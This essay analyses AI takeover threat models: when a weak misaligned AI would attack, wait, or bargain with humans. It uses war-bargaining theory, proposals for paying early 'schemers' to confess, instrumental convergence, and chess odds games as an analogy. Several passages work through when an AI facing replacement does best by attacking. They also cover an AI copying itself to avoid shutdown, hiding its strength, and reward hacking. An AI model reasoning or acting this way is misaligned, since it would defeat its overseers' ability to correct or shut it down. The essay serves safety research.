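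He also suggests that a first attack could set off others, as the remaining AIs realised that a crackdown was coming. People would then face many badly prepared attackers at once. That would be worse than meeting them one at a time, as in the Lanchester example of a small army that defeats a large one by fighting it in separate groups. It would still be better than facing the same AIs years later, when they were ready.

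Patient AIs could prevent the warning altogether by cooperating to restrain reckless ones. titotal doubts this would work. If even a tenth of the AIs were irrational, the others could not be sure whom they were dealing with, and any member of the conspiracy might gain a great deal by betraying it. He concedes that his argument would fail if capability rose very suddenly, since an AI might go from harmless to unbeatable before any weaker one had time to fail, but he considers that extremely unlikely.

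Accidents and human misuse of AI could also serve as warning shots. A logistics system might misclassify a smallpox sample as a harmless parcel and start an epidemic. People might use AI to try to rob Fort Knox or take over a company, and far more people want to do those things than want to rule the world. Such events could make the public as afraid of AI as an AI rebellion would. AI agents attacked real systems in 2026, so there is already some evidence of how people respond.

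### When waiting lowers the odds

An AI could attack early without being overconfident. Sotala's desperate AIs attack because they expect stronger rivals, and the same reasoning applies to two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage with enough preparation. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first, so each should act when its overall chance of success is highest.

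A single AI faces a similar choice if it expects its developers to replace it. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of winning today and would have a 30 per cent chance in a year if it were still running and undetected. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting the year undetected, waiting gives it a 3 per cent chance of winning, so it should wait. If it has only a 1 in 20 chance, waiting gives it a 1.5 per cent chance of winning, so it should attack now, even though it knows the attack will almost certainly fail.

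A low chance of winning does not deter an AI whose other options are worse, so strategic skill alone would not keep a weak AI peaceful. Sotala also points out that an AI that turns on its creators may not be trying to take over. It might only be trying to act more freely, or to put itself in a position to stop a stronger AI from taking over. These goals are easier to achieve than ruling the world, and an AI that would lose a war with humanity might still achieve them. Sotala thinks an attack that fails because it comes too soon could still cause hundreds of millions of deaths.

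Yet waiting may also benefit an AI. Sotala lists reasons people might free an AI themselves, including profit, competition, confidence that it is safe, and a belief that it deserves freedom. A company might officially use an AI only for advice, but if the advice had never been wrong, employees might be unwilling to risk their jobs by ignoring it. An AI that expected such trust would have a strong reason to behave well for a few more years.

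### What each side could gain from a deal

Instead of attacking or waiting, an AI could make a deal with its opponents. Political scientists have studied why opponents who could make a deal sometimes fight instead. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Whatever division of territory or money a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it in advance.

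In his example, two people can share 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both prefer to fighting.

Fearon makes three assumptions. Each side has a true probability of winning, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The two sides can divide what they are disputing, or one can compensate the other in some other way. He thinks this third assumption usually holds for states, which have bought and sold territory. But an AI with unusual goals might like gambling, and people might refuse on principle to share some things with a machine.

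In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this reasoning to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants. But the calculation works for any level of strength, and it shows that a weak AI might settle for very little.

Let p be the AI's chance of winning, and let d be the share of everything that a war would destroy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the value of fighting in this version of the model. The winner takes what is left, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. The AI will not accept less than p(1 − d). Humans will not accept less than (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most they can give away is

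1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + d

The bargaining range therefore runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, the share that the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose the AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of everything. Fighting is worth 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent, to the AI, and 0.98 × 0.8, or 78.4 per cent, to humans. Any deal that gives the AI between 1.6 and 21.6 per cent is better than war for both. (Goldstein's text gives (1 − p)(1 − d) as the upper end. In this example that would be 78.4 per cent, which is what humans can expect from fighting and far more than they could sensibly give away.)

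If humans could make a single final offer, they would need to concede only slightly more than 1.6 per cent and could keep the rest of the savings. So a weak AI has little bargaining power, but a small concession would satisfy it.

Without a deal, whether the AI would attack depends on what it already has. In Powell's terms, a side is dissatisfied if fighting is worth more to it than the status quo. An AI that could expect to get 5 per cent of what it wanted by cooperating would be worse off starting this war, from which it could expect only 1.6 per cent. But an AI that expected its developers to delete it, and cared about nothing that would happen afterwards, would get nothing from peace, so it would prefer to fight even if it expected far less than 1.6 per cent. For example, titotal imagines an AI that attacks with a one-in-a-million chance of winning because the prize is the whole galaxy.

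An AI's goals, including whether it cares about its own survival, affect how attractive a desperate gamble would be when it faces deletion. In Bostrom's example, an AI that expects a successor with the same goals loses almost nothing when it is switched off, so the threat of deletion gives it little reason to go to war.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Now suppose the AI believes its chance of winning is 30 per cent, while humans correctly put it at 2 per cent. The AI demands at least 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. Humans will still give no more than 21.6 per cent, so no deal satisfies both sides. A fully informed AI would have accepted a tenth of what this one demands.

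The bargaining range disappears when the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of everything at stake that war would destroy. The gap must be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20 per cent, but only about 5 points if it would destroy 5 per cent. If war would destroy half or more, no disagreement about the odds can eliminate the range. Misjudgement therefore starts wars most easily when they are expected to destroy little, and an AI might expect that of a digital conflict.

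Fearon argues that rational opponents who disagree about their chances of winning should know that only one estimate can be right, which gives them a reason to compare information. But each side may gain by misleading the other. A weak AI might exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it because a convincing demonstration could lead people to shut it down.

Goldstein thinks AIs and humans would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Multiple-choice tests of an AI's knowledge do not show how likely it is to win. Earlier wars provide evidence about human armies, but none was fought between humans and AI. AIs may also analyse evidence differently from people. Many people may assume that an AI can only be an obedient tool. They would then put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to offer the AI anything.

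An AI with poor strategic judgement is more likely to lose a fight. It is also more likely to get into one, because an AI that overestimates itself will refuse deals that a better judge would accept.

### Power that changes over time

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fail to make peace if the odds are about to change. Suppose the AI has a 2 per cent chance of winning a war this year but will have a 60 per cent chance next year. Each year's resources are worth 1, and war destroys 20 per cent of them from then on. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784 a year, or 1.568 over the two years. If they make peace, the AI might let them have everything this year, but next year it could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.52. Humans would therefore get at most 1.52 from peace, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

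Both sides would prefer a lasting agreement. If the AI took 5 per cent each year, humans would get 1.9 and the AI would get 0.1, about three times its expected gain from fighting now. But humans have no reason to believe that the AI would keep to 5 per cent once it was strong. In this example, a rise to 54 per cent or less would allow a peaceful solution. Powell shows that such large and rapid shifts lie behind several causes of war that appear different, including preventive attacks and the advantage of striking first.

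Goldstein sees AI as the rising power. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may help improve their successors. Humans might attack before the balance of power shifts, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that foresaw this might attack first.

But his picture of a single rising power fits AI systems as a group better than it fits one of them. A particular model does not usually gain much strength after its release, while its rivals and successors do. So whether a weak AI attacks or waits depends a good deal on whether those other systems share its goals. It can wait for them if they do, but otherwise it is a declining power, and its best opportunity to fight may be now.

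Some bargains would change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to let humans install an off-switch, it would be much weaker in every later negotiation, as humans would be if they agreed to let it improve itself. Goldstein compares such disputes to the struggle over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had a military advantage. Compromise is hard because even limited self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger.

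If a war did begin, it might be hard to contain, which is another reason why even an AI's defeat could be very destructive. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory or civilians of their own, so the two sides would have fewer boundaries to respect. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show it too.

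An AI strong enough to win might still not take everything. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under fairly weak conditions, even a greedy superintelligence would refrain from complete plunder. This is partly because a ruler who expects to keep taking a share of what people produce benefits when they prosper. Such restraint might make defeat less bad for humans, but they would still have lost control.

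### Paying early AIs to cooperate

A weak AI with poor prospects and modest demands is a promising partner for a deal. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops this idea. A schemer here is an AI that secretly works against its developers. An early schemer has at most about a 1 per cent chance of having significant control of the future after the rapid development of AI.

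The proposal opens with an imaginary company in 2028. Its AI, CoCo-Q, would like to seize power but realises it has no reasonable chance, so it never makes a serious attempt, and the company learns nothing about the AI's real goals. Some months later the company deploys a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and the deployment eventually leads to a takeover. In this story, the argument from weakness is right about CoCo-Q but doesn't make the company safe from CoCo-R.

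Redwood Research suggests that the company could have offered CoCo-Q a deal. The AI would reveal that it was misaligned, do honest work on making later systems safe and not try to take over. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people could better judge whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, such as a cause it cared about or computing time for copies of itself.

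The AI's alternatives are not very good. It will probably soon be obsolete. A successor might share its goals, but only by luck, because training can produce many different goals. A successor with other goals might reward the AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms before the successor exists. The AI could try to influence the successor's goals, but its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to work in secret and with less feedback than they had. Humans already exist and can negotiate with the AI openly.

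Not every early AI would want much. One might care mainly about its own welfare or a particular cause, such as the treatment of animals. Even an AI that wanted as many resources as possible might accept a deal with humans, because its help could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs and so leave more for both sides to share.

A reply to *Making deals with early schemers* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that much of the benefit of a deal might come from the AI's confession itself. If everyone is relying on an AI that they believe to be aligned, proof that it is not would be extremely valuable. People might even become too frightened to use the AI widely, and would then get less of the other help that the deal was supposed to provide. The confession would warn people of the danger without an attack.

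Revealing its misalignment would also expose the AI to a serious risk. Powell observes that Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler in 1939 because it had become more certain of his aims. Developers who learned that their AI was misaligned might react the same way and delete it. The AI therefore needs some assurance before it says anything, and Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is the difficulty of making believable promises.

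The earlier example shows roughly how much trust is necessary. The AI with a 2 per cent chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 1.6 per cent of resources. If it thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that humans would keep their promise, they would have to promise it 16 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, they would have to promise 32 per cent, more than the 21.6 per cent they could spare. Redwood Research also points out that a huge promise is hard to believe.

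AIs have special reasons to doubt that a deal is real or that people will honor it. Developers control what an AI learns in training and much of what it sees afterwards, so they could offer it a fake deal as a test. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue anyone who breaks a contract. Even if money reached an account in its name, people could take it back. *Agenda*, a post about trading with partly misaligned AIs, says that the infrastructure for such deals does not yet exist.

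Humans would also have doubts about an agreement. They could check a confession fairly easily, but they might need years to find out whether an AI had done its best research or had really given up on taking over. The AI might also behave as though it had different goals in different conversations, so an agreement made in one would not bind it in the next.

It is also unclear who could make a deal with an AI on humanity's behalf. An AI company cannot promise a share of the world's future resources, and a government might be alarmed to find the company negotiating with an AI it knew was misaligned. The company could offer its own money, but that might not interest an AI with large ambitions. If an AI's wishes are so small that they would take almost no resources to grant, it may be wrong to grant them only in exchange for its help.

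Timing could also prevent a deal. People gain little from a deal with an AI that they can already control completely, and they may not be able to offer enough to an AI that has a good chance of winning. If capabilities rise quickly, AI might go from the first stage to the second in only a few months.

Small, quick exchanges avoid several of these problems. A developer could make an immediate, irrevocable payment for evidence that it could check right away. Neither side would have to trust the other for long, and each payment would give later AIs some reason to believe the next offer. A promise never to attempt a takeover is much harder to get this way, because nobody can check at the time of payment whether the AI will keep it.

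## Whether the argument needs the AI's goals to be bad

An AI with a harmless goal can come into conflict with humans, and it can lose for the same reasons as an AI with a harmful one. Suppose an AI is cataloguing a museum's beetles and has six hours of work left when the technicians decide to switch it off. Its only goal is to finish the catalogue, so it copies itself to the computer in the ticket office. It is now in a contest with the technicians because it is trying to keep running after they have decided to stop it. It will probably lose if it failed to foresee that the cashier would notice in the morning, if her computer is too slow, or if nobody in the building will help it.

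The argument from weakness does not depend on what the AI values. It requires a contest between aims that cannot all be achieved, but those aims need not be evil. Goldstein assumes that the AI's goals conflict with ours, then studies the incentives each side faces, whatever the AI wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so even a coffee-fetching machine has some reason to avoid being switched off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Stephen Hawking's comparison of a superintelligence with someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

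### Are bad goals a sign of bad judgement?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for rejecting the idea that a hostile AI would lose because it is vain or cruel, as film villains often do. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that by intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding effective means to an end. Someone who wants to poison a reservoir and someone who wants to protect it both need to know when the guards change, and the poisoner is no more likely to get the time wrong.

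The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense. But they argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on and revise its goals, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence. If they are right, an AI with monstrous goals must lack an ability it needs to threaten humanity, so its bad goals would be evidence of weakness. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. This seems a good reply, since some of those people were capable enough to take over states. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI might recognise moral truths, if there are any, and still not act on them.

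The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A tall person can weigh less than a short one, though tall people usually weigh more. Similarly, AIs with bad goals might usually be less competent because of how developers make them.

### When training produces both goals and skill

Developers use one training process to give an AI both its goals and its abilities, so if they got the goals wrong, that may be a sign that they also did a poor job on its strategic skill.

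The main reply is that an AI's skill may carry over to new situations when its intended goals do not. Bales and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Shah and others trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers put it in places without monsters, it could still find and collect shields, and it kept doing so even though they no longer served any purpose. In another case, designers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win. It scored very well by steering in circles to collect points repeatedly, but it raced very badly.

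An AI's goals may go wrong more easily than its skills. An AI that steers a boat badly scores poorly whatever its goal is, so training corrects the bad steering. But Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. A student who wants to cure patients and one who only wants to impress the examiners may both get top marks in a medical exam, so the exam gives the second student no reason to change.

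These examples come from simple games, and a system that gathers shields where nothing attacks it may just be following a habit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss the possibility that advanced AI will be a collection of such habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Misalignment and poor strategy would then have the same cause, and an AI that misbehaved in unfamiliar situations would also tend to fight badly in them. They answer that a highly capable AI would almost certainly have learned to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems. But they are writing about AI that is better than humans at nearly every mental task. For a weaker AI, misalignment might still be some evidence of incompetence, depending on what went wrong in training.

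### Whether there would be a contest

Even if an AI's goals are no guide to its competence, they still matter to the argument because they affect whether it comes into conflict with humans, whether it will act despite a low chance of success, what counts as failure, who will help it and which tactics it refuses to use.

The usual reason to expect a contest between AIs and humans is instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals will all seek things such as survival, money and influence, because these are useful for almost any goal.

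Seeking power does not always create opponents. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while making other people healthier. An AI that invents a better way of mining could likewise gain resources without taking anyone's. An AI comes into conflict with people if it takes what they already have, or if it wants to control them, either to make them work for it or to keep them from interfering.

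Instrumental convergence may also be weaker than it sounds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't intend to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to accumulate resources first.

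Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what it would tend to choose. He finds three biases:

- It favours choices that leave less to chance. An agent that can have an apple, a pear or a coin toss between them never does better with the toss than with its favourite fruit.
- It favours keeping its present desires.
- It favours choices that give it more choices later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of two others, its favourite of the three is behind the second door two times out of three.

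He does not find a general bias towards survival or towards acquiring resources. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to choose an option than if it picked at random, and that choice may still be quite unlikely. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. If that is right, an AI has one less reason to resist developers who want to retrain it.

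Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He proves that power, on several definitions, is useful for most possible goals, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which implies that it predicts less about a weak AI.

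A simple calculation shows how much an AI's chance of winning could affect whether it prefers to rebel. Suppose the AI's desires are random, so that it values each possible outcome somewhere between 0 and 1. If it obeys, it can choose the best of three outcomes. If it rebels and wins, it can have almost anything, which is worth about 1. If it rebels and loses, people shut it down, an outcome that also has a random value. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the AI prefers rebellion for 86 per cent of possible desires. This falls to 54 per cent with a 60 per cent chance of winning, and to 25 per cent with a 1 per cent chance. In nearly all of the cases that make up that 25 per cent, the AI would rather be shut down than have any of the three outcomes available if it obeys.

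Sharadin raises a further objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise it, extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and trying to get it has downsides. They reply that disempowering humanity would bring great benefits to a sufficiently superior AI, with very few downsides. An AI could also seek power alongside more direct ways of reaching its goal, just as people who know that water matters most for staying alive still look after the rest of their health. But a failed attempt at power would do a weak AI serious harm, so their reply gives little reason to think it would try. They also note that Gallow deals mostly with one-off decisions, whereas a dangerous AI would probably make a long series of them.

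All of this depends on how well random desires represent the ones an AI would actually have. Bales and colleagues point out that developers' intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain an AI's goals. A company that trains an AI to make as much money as possible has given it a reason to seek resources, whether or not random goals would do so on average.

### Modest goals and unlimited ones

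An AI with little chance of winning may still rebel if its ambitions are large enough. Suppose two equally skilled AIs can each keep one unit of resources by obeying, or rebel with a 1 per cent chance of getting a thousand units and a 99 per cent chance of ending up with none. The first AI values every extra unit as much as the last, so the gamble is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units to it and it rebels. The second has no use for more than one unit, so the gamble is worth only 0.01 units to it and it obeys.

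Bales calls goals broadly scoped if they cover long periods and large scales, and narrowly scoped if they don't. A stock-trading AI's goal might be broad, such as making as much money as possible forever, or narrow, such as giving good advice on just one trade within the next minute. He thinks it is an open question which kind of goals future AIs will have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals.

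A small task can also lead to large ambitions if the AI cares about very small improvements in its chance of success. The museum's AI might have a reason to take control of the local power station in case of a blackout. But if the AI would be likely to fail, trying would make it more likely that someone switched it off before it finished its work on the beetles. A weak AI that judges its chances correctly therefore has a reason to leave the power station alone.

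An AI's goals also determine what would count as defeat. If the technicians find the beetle-cataloguing AI in the ticket office after seven hours and delete it, they take control of the computer, but the AI has already finished the catalogue and fully achieved its goal. An AI whose goal is to reveal a secret needs to publish it only once, whereas one whose goal is to direct civilisation for the next thousand years has to gain control and keep it for that long.

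People can also be defeated in different ways. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AIs have illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. An AI too weak to disenfranchise everyone might still dominate a company or a town. That would fall short of an AI takeover, but few people living there would say the AI had lost.

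### Helpers and forbidden tactics

An AI whose goals appeal to people can recruit them openly, so bad goals are a disadvantage in this respect. Volunteers might give money and computers to an AI that wanted to protect whales, but an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to lie about its plans or look for unusual people willing to help. Bales also expects that in a world with many competing AIs, people could form alliances with some of them against others.

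The disadvantage is limited because some people would find a harmful plan attractive. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them achieve world domination. AIs might also ally with each other. Bales imagines AIs with narrow goals signing a binding contract to seize control and use it to pursue all their goals. He considers this possible only under strong assumptions about their power and ability to coordinate.

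Bad goals may even give an AI a tactical advantage. Bales mentions that training might firmly limit the means AIs will use, so that they refuse to harm humans even when harm would serve the AIs' goals. Such an AI could not use blackmail or poison, and an opponent who knew this would not have to guard against either. Rendall and colleagues think AIs that do not prioritize power will probably lose influence to those that do. A reputation for keeping promises is also useful, as the difficulty of making deals with an untrusted AI suggests, but an unscrupulous AI can keep its promises for as long as doing so benefits it.

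### A well-meaning AI would lose too

Suppose a governor orders the AI that manages police records to draw up a list of opponents to arrest. The AI refuses and tries to warn a newspaper. If it has no money, no access to the outside world and no human allies, the governor's technicians can cut it off and retrain it before its warning reaches anyone. Every premise of the argument from weakness applies to this AI as much as to a hostile one.

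Anyone reassured by the argument that humans can always overpower a weak AI should therefore also accept that whoever controls the AI can override its objections. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar dilemma for AI powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take over if it is misaligned, but if it does what its operators want, they can use it to take over themselves. In their sense of the word, an AI aligned with the governor would have given him his list, and one that refused would be misaligned with him, even though people might be very glad that it refused.

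The same applies to the hope that good AIs will protect humanity from bad ones. Bales suggests that AIs that care about human flourishing might set up safeguards limiting what other AIs can do to people. They could do this only if they were strong enough to enforce the limits, and they might have to do it while refusing to use some of their opponents' tactics.

A well-meaning AI does have some advantages. Judges, journalists and ordinary citizens might take its side once they knew what it was trying to do. It may also need less power than an AI trying to take over, because it can withhold its help without defeating anyone. Refusing to compile the governor's list is enough if nobody else can do it, but achieves very little if he can quickly buy another AI.

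Even if an AI means well, people may be better off if it is weak enough for them to stop. It could be wrong about who is in danger, or decide that protecting people requires locking them up.

### When a much stronger AI would spare people

The weaker side does not always lose everything. In the June 2026 version of *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson makes humans the weaker side and assumes that a superintelligence gives no weight to their welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

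If people can still punish the AI, it will buy rather than steal as long as their threat is credible. The threat is credible only if punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. An AI that expects to lose its producers may take less so that they stay.

Thompson then removes the rivals, so that people have nowhere to go. The AI can steal everything now, after which people have little reason to produce much, or it can take a regular share as a tax. Let S be what it gets in the first year by stealing, s what it gets in each later year after stealing, and T what it gets each year by taxing. Let δ be the value it puts on something a year away, as a fraction of the value of having it now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1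 − δ), so the AI prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can take everything now, gaining 10 (S) immediately and 1 (s) in each later period, or tax humans for 4 (T) in every period. Its patience is δ, the value it places on a gain one period away relative to the same gain now. The AI taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. With δ at 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing 19. With δ at 0.5, the AI is less patient and takes everything, because taxing is worth 8 and stealing 11. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

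In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on until the AI pays them in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If the trade would be worth 3 to the AI without any delay, and ignoring people would be worth 2, the AI pays as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a third. Thompson concludes that complete plunder happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is not patient.

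The result depends heavily on people having something to offer the AI. Bales argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would gain little from human labour because it could do the work better itself. In the example above, suppose the AI could seize the mines, replace the miners with machines and collect 5 a year afterwards. Then s is larger than T, and with δ at 0.9 stealing is worth 55 while taxing is still worth 40, so even a patient AI does better by stealing.

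Thompson answers that even an AI that was better at everything might leave the mining to people, because it had more valuable uses for its own time. That is a sound reason for trade, but people's work might still be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they used. He suggests that if the AI needed nothing people made, they could pay it to do less damage. However, they would still need something it wanted to pay it with.

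Bales finds it consoling that an AI this capable might have little reason to control people, since they could neither help it much nor threaten it. He suggests that the danger of AIs seeking power over people may be greatest in a middle range of ability, where they are strong enough to get that power but still weak enough to need it. Perhaps no AI will ever be in that range, if any system able to control people would have nothing to gain from them.

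Thompson's reasoning can also apply to how people treat a weak AI. A company that depends on an AI's future work has a reason not to destroy it, just as the superintelligence in his argument has a reason not to ruin the miners. But a company can usually retrain the AI or run another copy, so an AI that threatens to stop working has much less bargaining power than a miner who makes the same threat.

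The model also bears on some researchers' proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would immediately take whatever it could. A weak AI poses much less of this danger because it couldn't take very much, and an AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to spend years pretending to be loyal.

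## Games in which the stronger player starts with less

In the grandmaster analogy, both sides start with the same pieces, but an AI short of resources would start behind. Chess players have an old custom called giving odds, in which the stronger player removes one of their own pieces before the first move. The result then depends on whether their extra skill makes up for the missing piece.

### What a handicap does to a rating

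Chess ratings follow a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent has 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher has 0.91. These values come from the earlier contest formula with m = 1 and each player's strength set to 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, so every 400 points multiplies strength by ten.

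If a handicap costs A the equivalent of H rating points, the expected score becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A + H)/400))

The two sides are even when H equals the difference between their ratings. We can therefore measure how much a missing knight weakens a program by finding the human players who score 50 per cent against it. The effect varies with the standard of play. Beginners lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters, but a grandmaster who lost a knight for nothing against another grandmaster would normally resign.

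An international master typically has a rating of about 2400 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and a grandmaster has at least 2500. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is rated a little above 2800.

### Chess with a piece missing

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. In March 2024, its ordinary version started without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3 in fast games. Developers then trained networks for games in which the program starts with fewer pieces. The next grandmaster to try, Awonder Liang, lost 9½–4½. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he had three minutes plus two seconds a move in ten of those games, of which he drew four and lost six.

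A weaker grandmaster did better with more time. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, played eight games against Leela. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela replied at once. Benjamin won 4½–3½. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report on the match, explains that he won the first two games by using symmetrical pawns to block the position, a kind of position chess programs have long handled badly. Once ahead, he played safely and twice took a draw from a better position.

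The most careful test of a larger handicap took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money. They sat together in a chess club, where cheating was difficult. Leela played at blitz speed on one home computer, playing up to a dozen games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for 22 points out of 31. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so by Elo's formula Leela performed at a rating of 2321 without the rook. Most players were under 24 and probably better than their ratings, so the true figure may be higher.

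Humans had to play extremely well to win. No human won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

In blitz games, with three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela started a rook down against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, about 600 points higher than in the slow games. Extra time helps the weaker player more. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early post about these games, therefore suggests that anyone who can win slow games at a given handicap has a "fair time control", a speed at which the two sides are even.

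Most grandmasters can no longer come out ahead against the chess engine Leela at blitz speed, even when it starts without its queen and they start without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a 300-dollar prize for the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games at these odds. Leela scored more than 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong players, so the organiser, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, gave the humans an extra second a move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so this added over a minute to their three-minute allowance. Masters and grandmasters then played over 400 more games, but only Jeffery Xiong, rated above 2700 at blitz, made a winning score, 20–14, and the next best score was 25–32.

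Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers, and most of the break-even ratings below are his own estimates.

| Leela starts without | Time for each human | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
| Both knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
| A rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
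| A queen (human without a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2600 |
| A queen | blitz | nearly 2400 |

The figure for two knights comes from only five games. Knight odds at slow speeds also need more testing, because Benjamin, rated well below 2600, won his match. Leela has improved since then, though.

### How large these handicaps are

Players usually count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full army without its king is worth 39. Leela has 92 per cent of this when it starts without a knight, 87 per cent without a rook and 77 per cent without a queen. Kaufman thinks the usual values suit the end of a game better than its beginning, but on any reasonable count these handicaps are much smaller than in the earlier examples, where an AI had 1 per cent of resources. One per cent of a chess army is less than half a pawn, so a player with that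 little would have only a king, and would lose to anyone who knows how to give checkmate, however well they played.

A small shortage still weakens a player considerably. VnExpress puts Leela's normal rating at over 3600. If Leela breaks even with a 2600-rated player when it starts without a knight, the missing knight lowers its rating by about 1,000 points and divides its strength by about 300. This estimate is rough, because programs get their ratings mainly from games against each other. In the contest formula, the missing knight reduces resources by only a thirteenth, so the exponent m would have to be about 70 to produce such a drop, far above the earlier table's maximum of 2.

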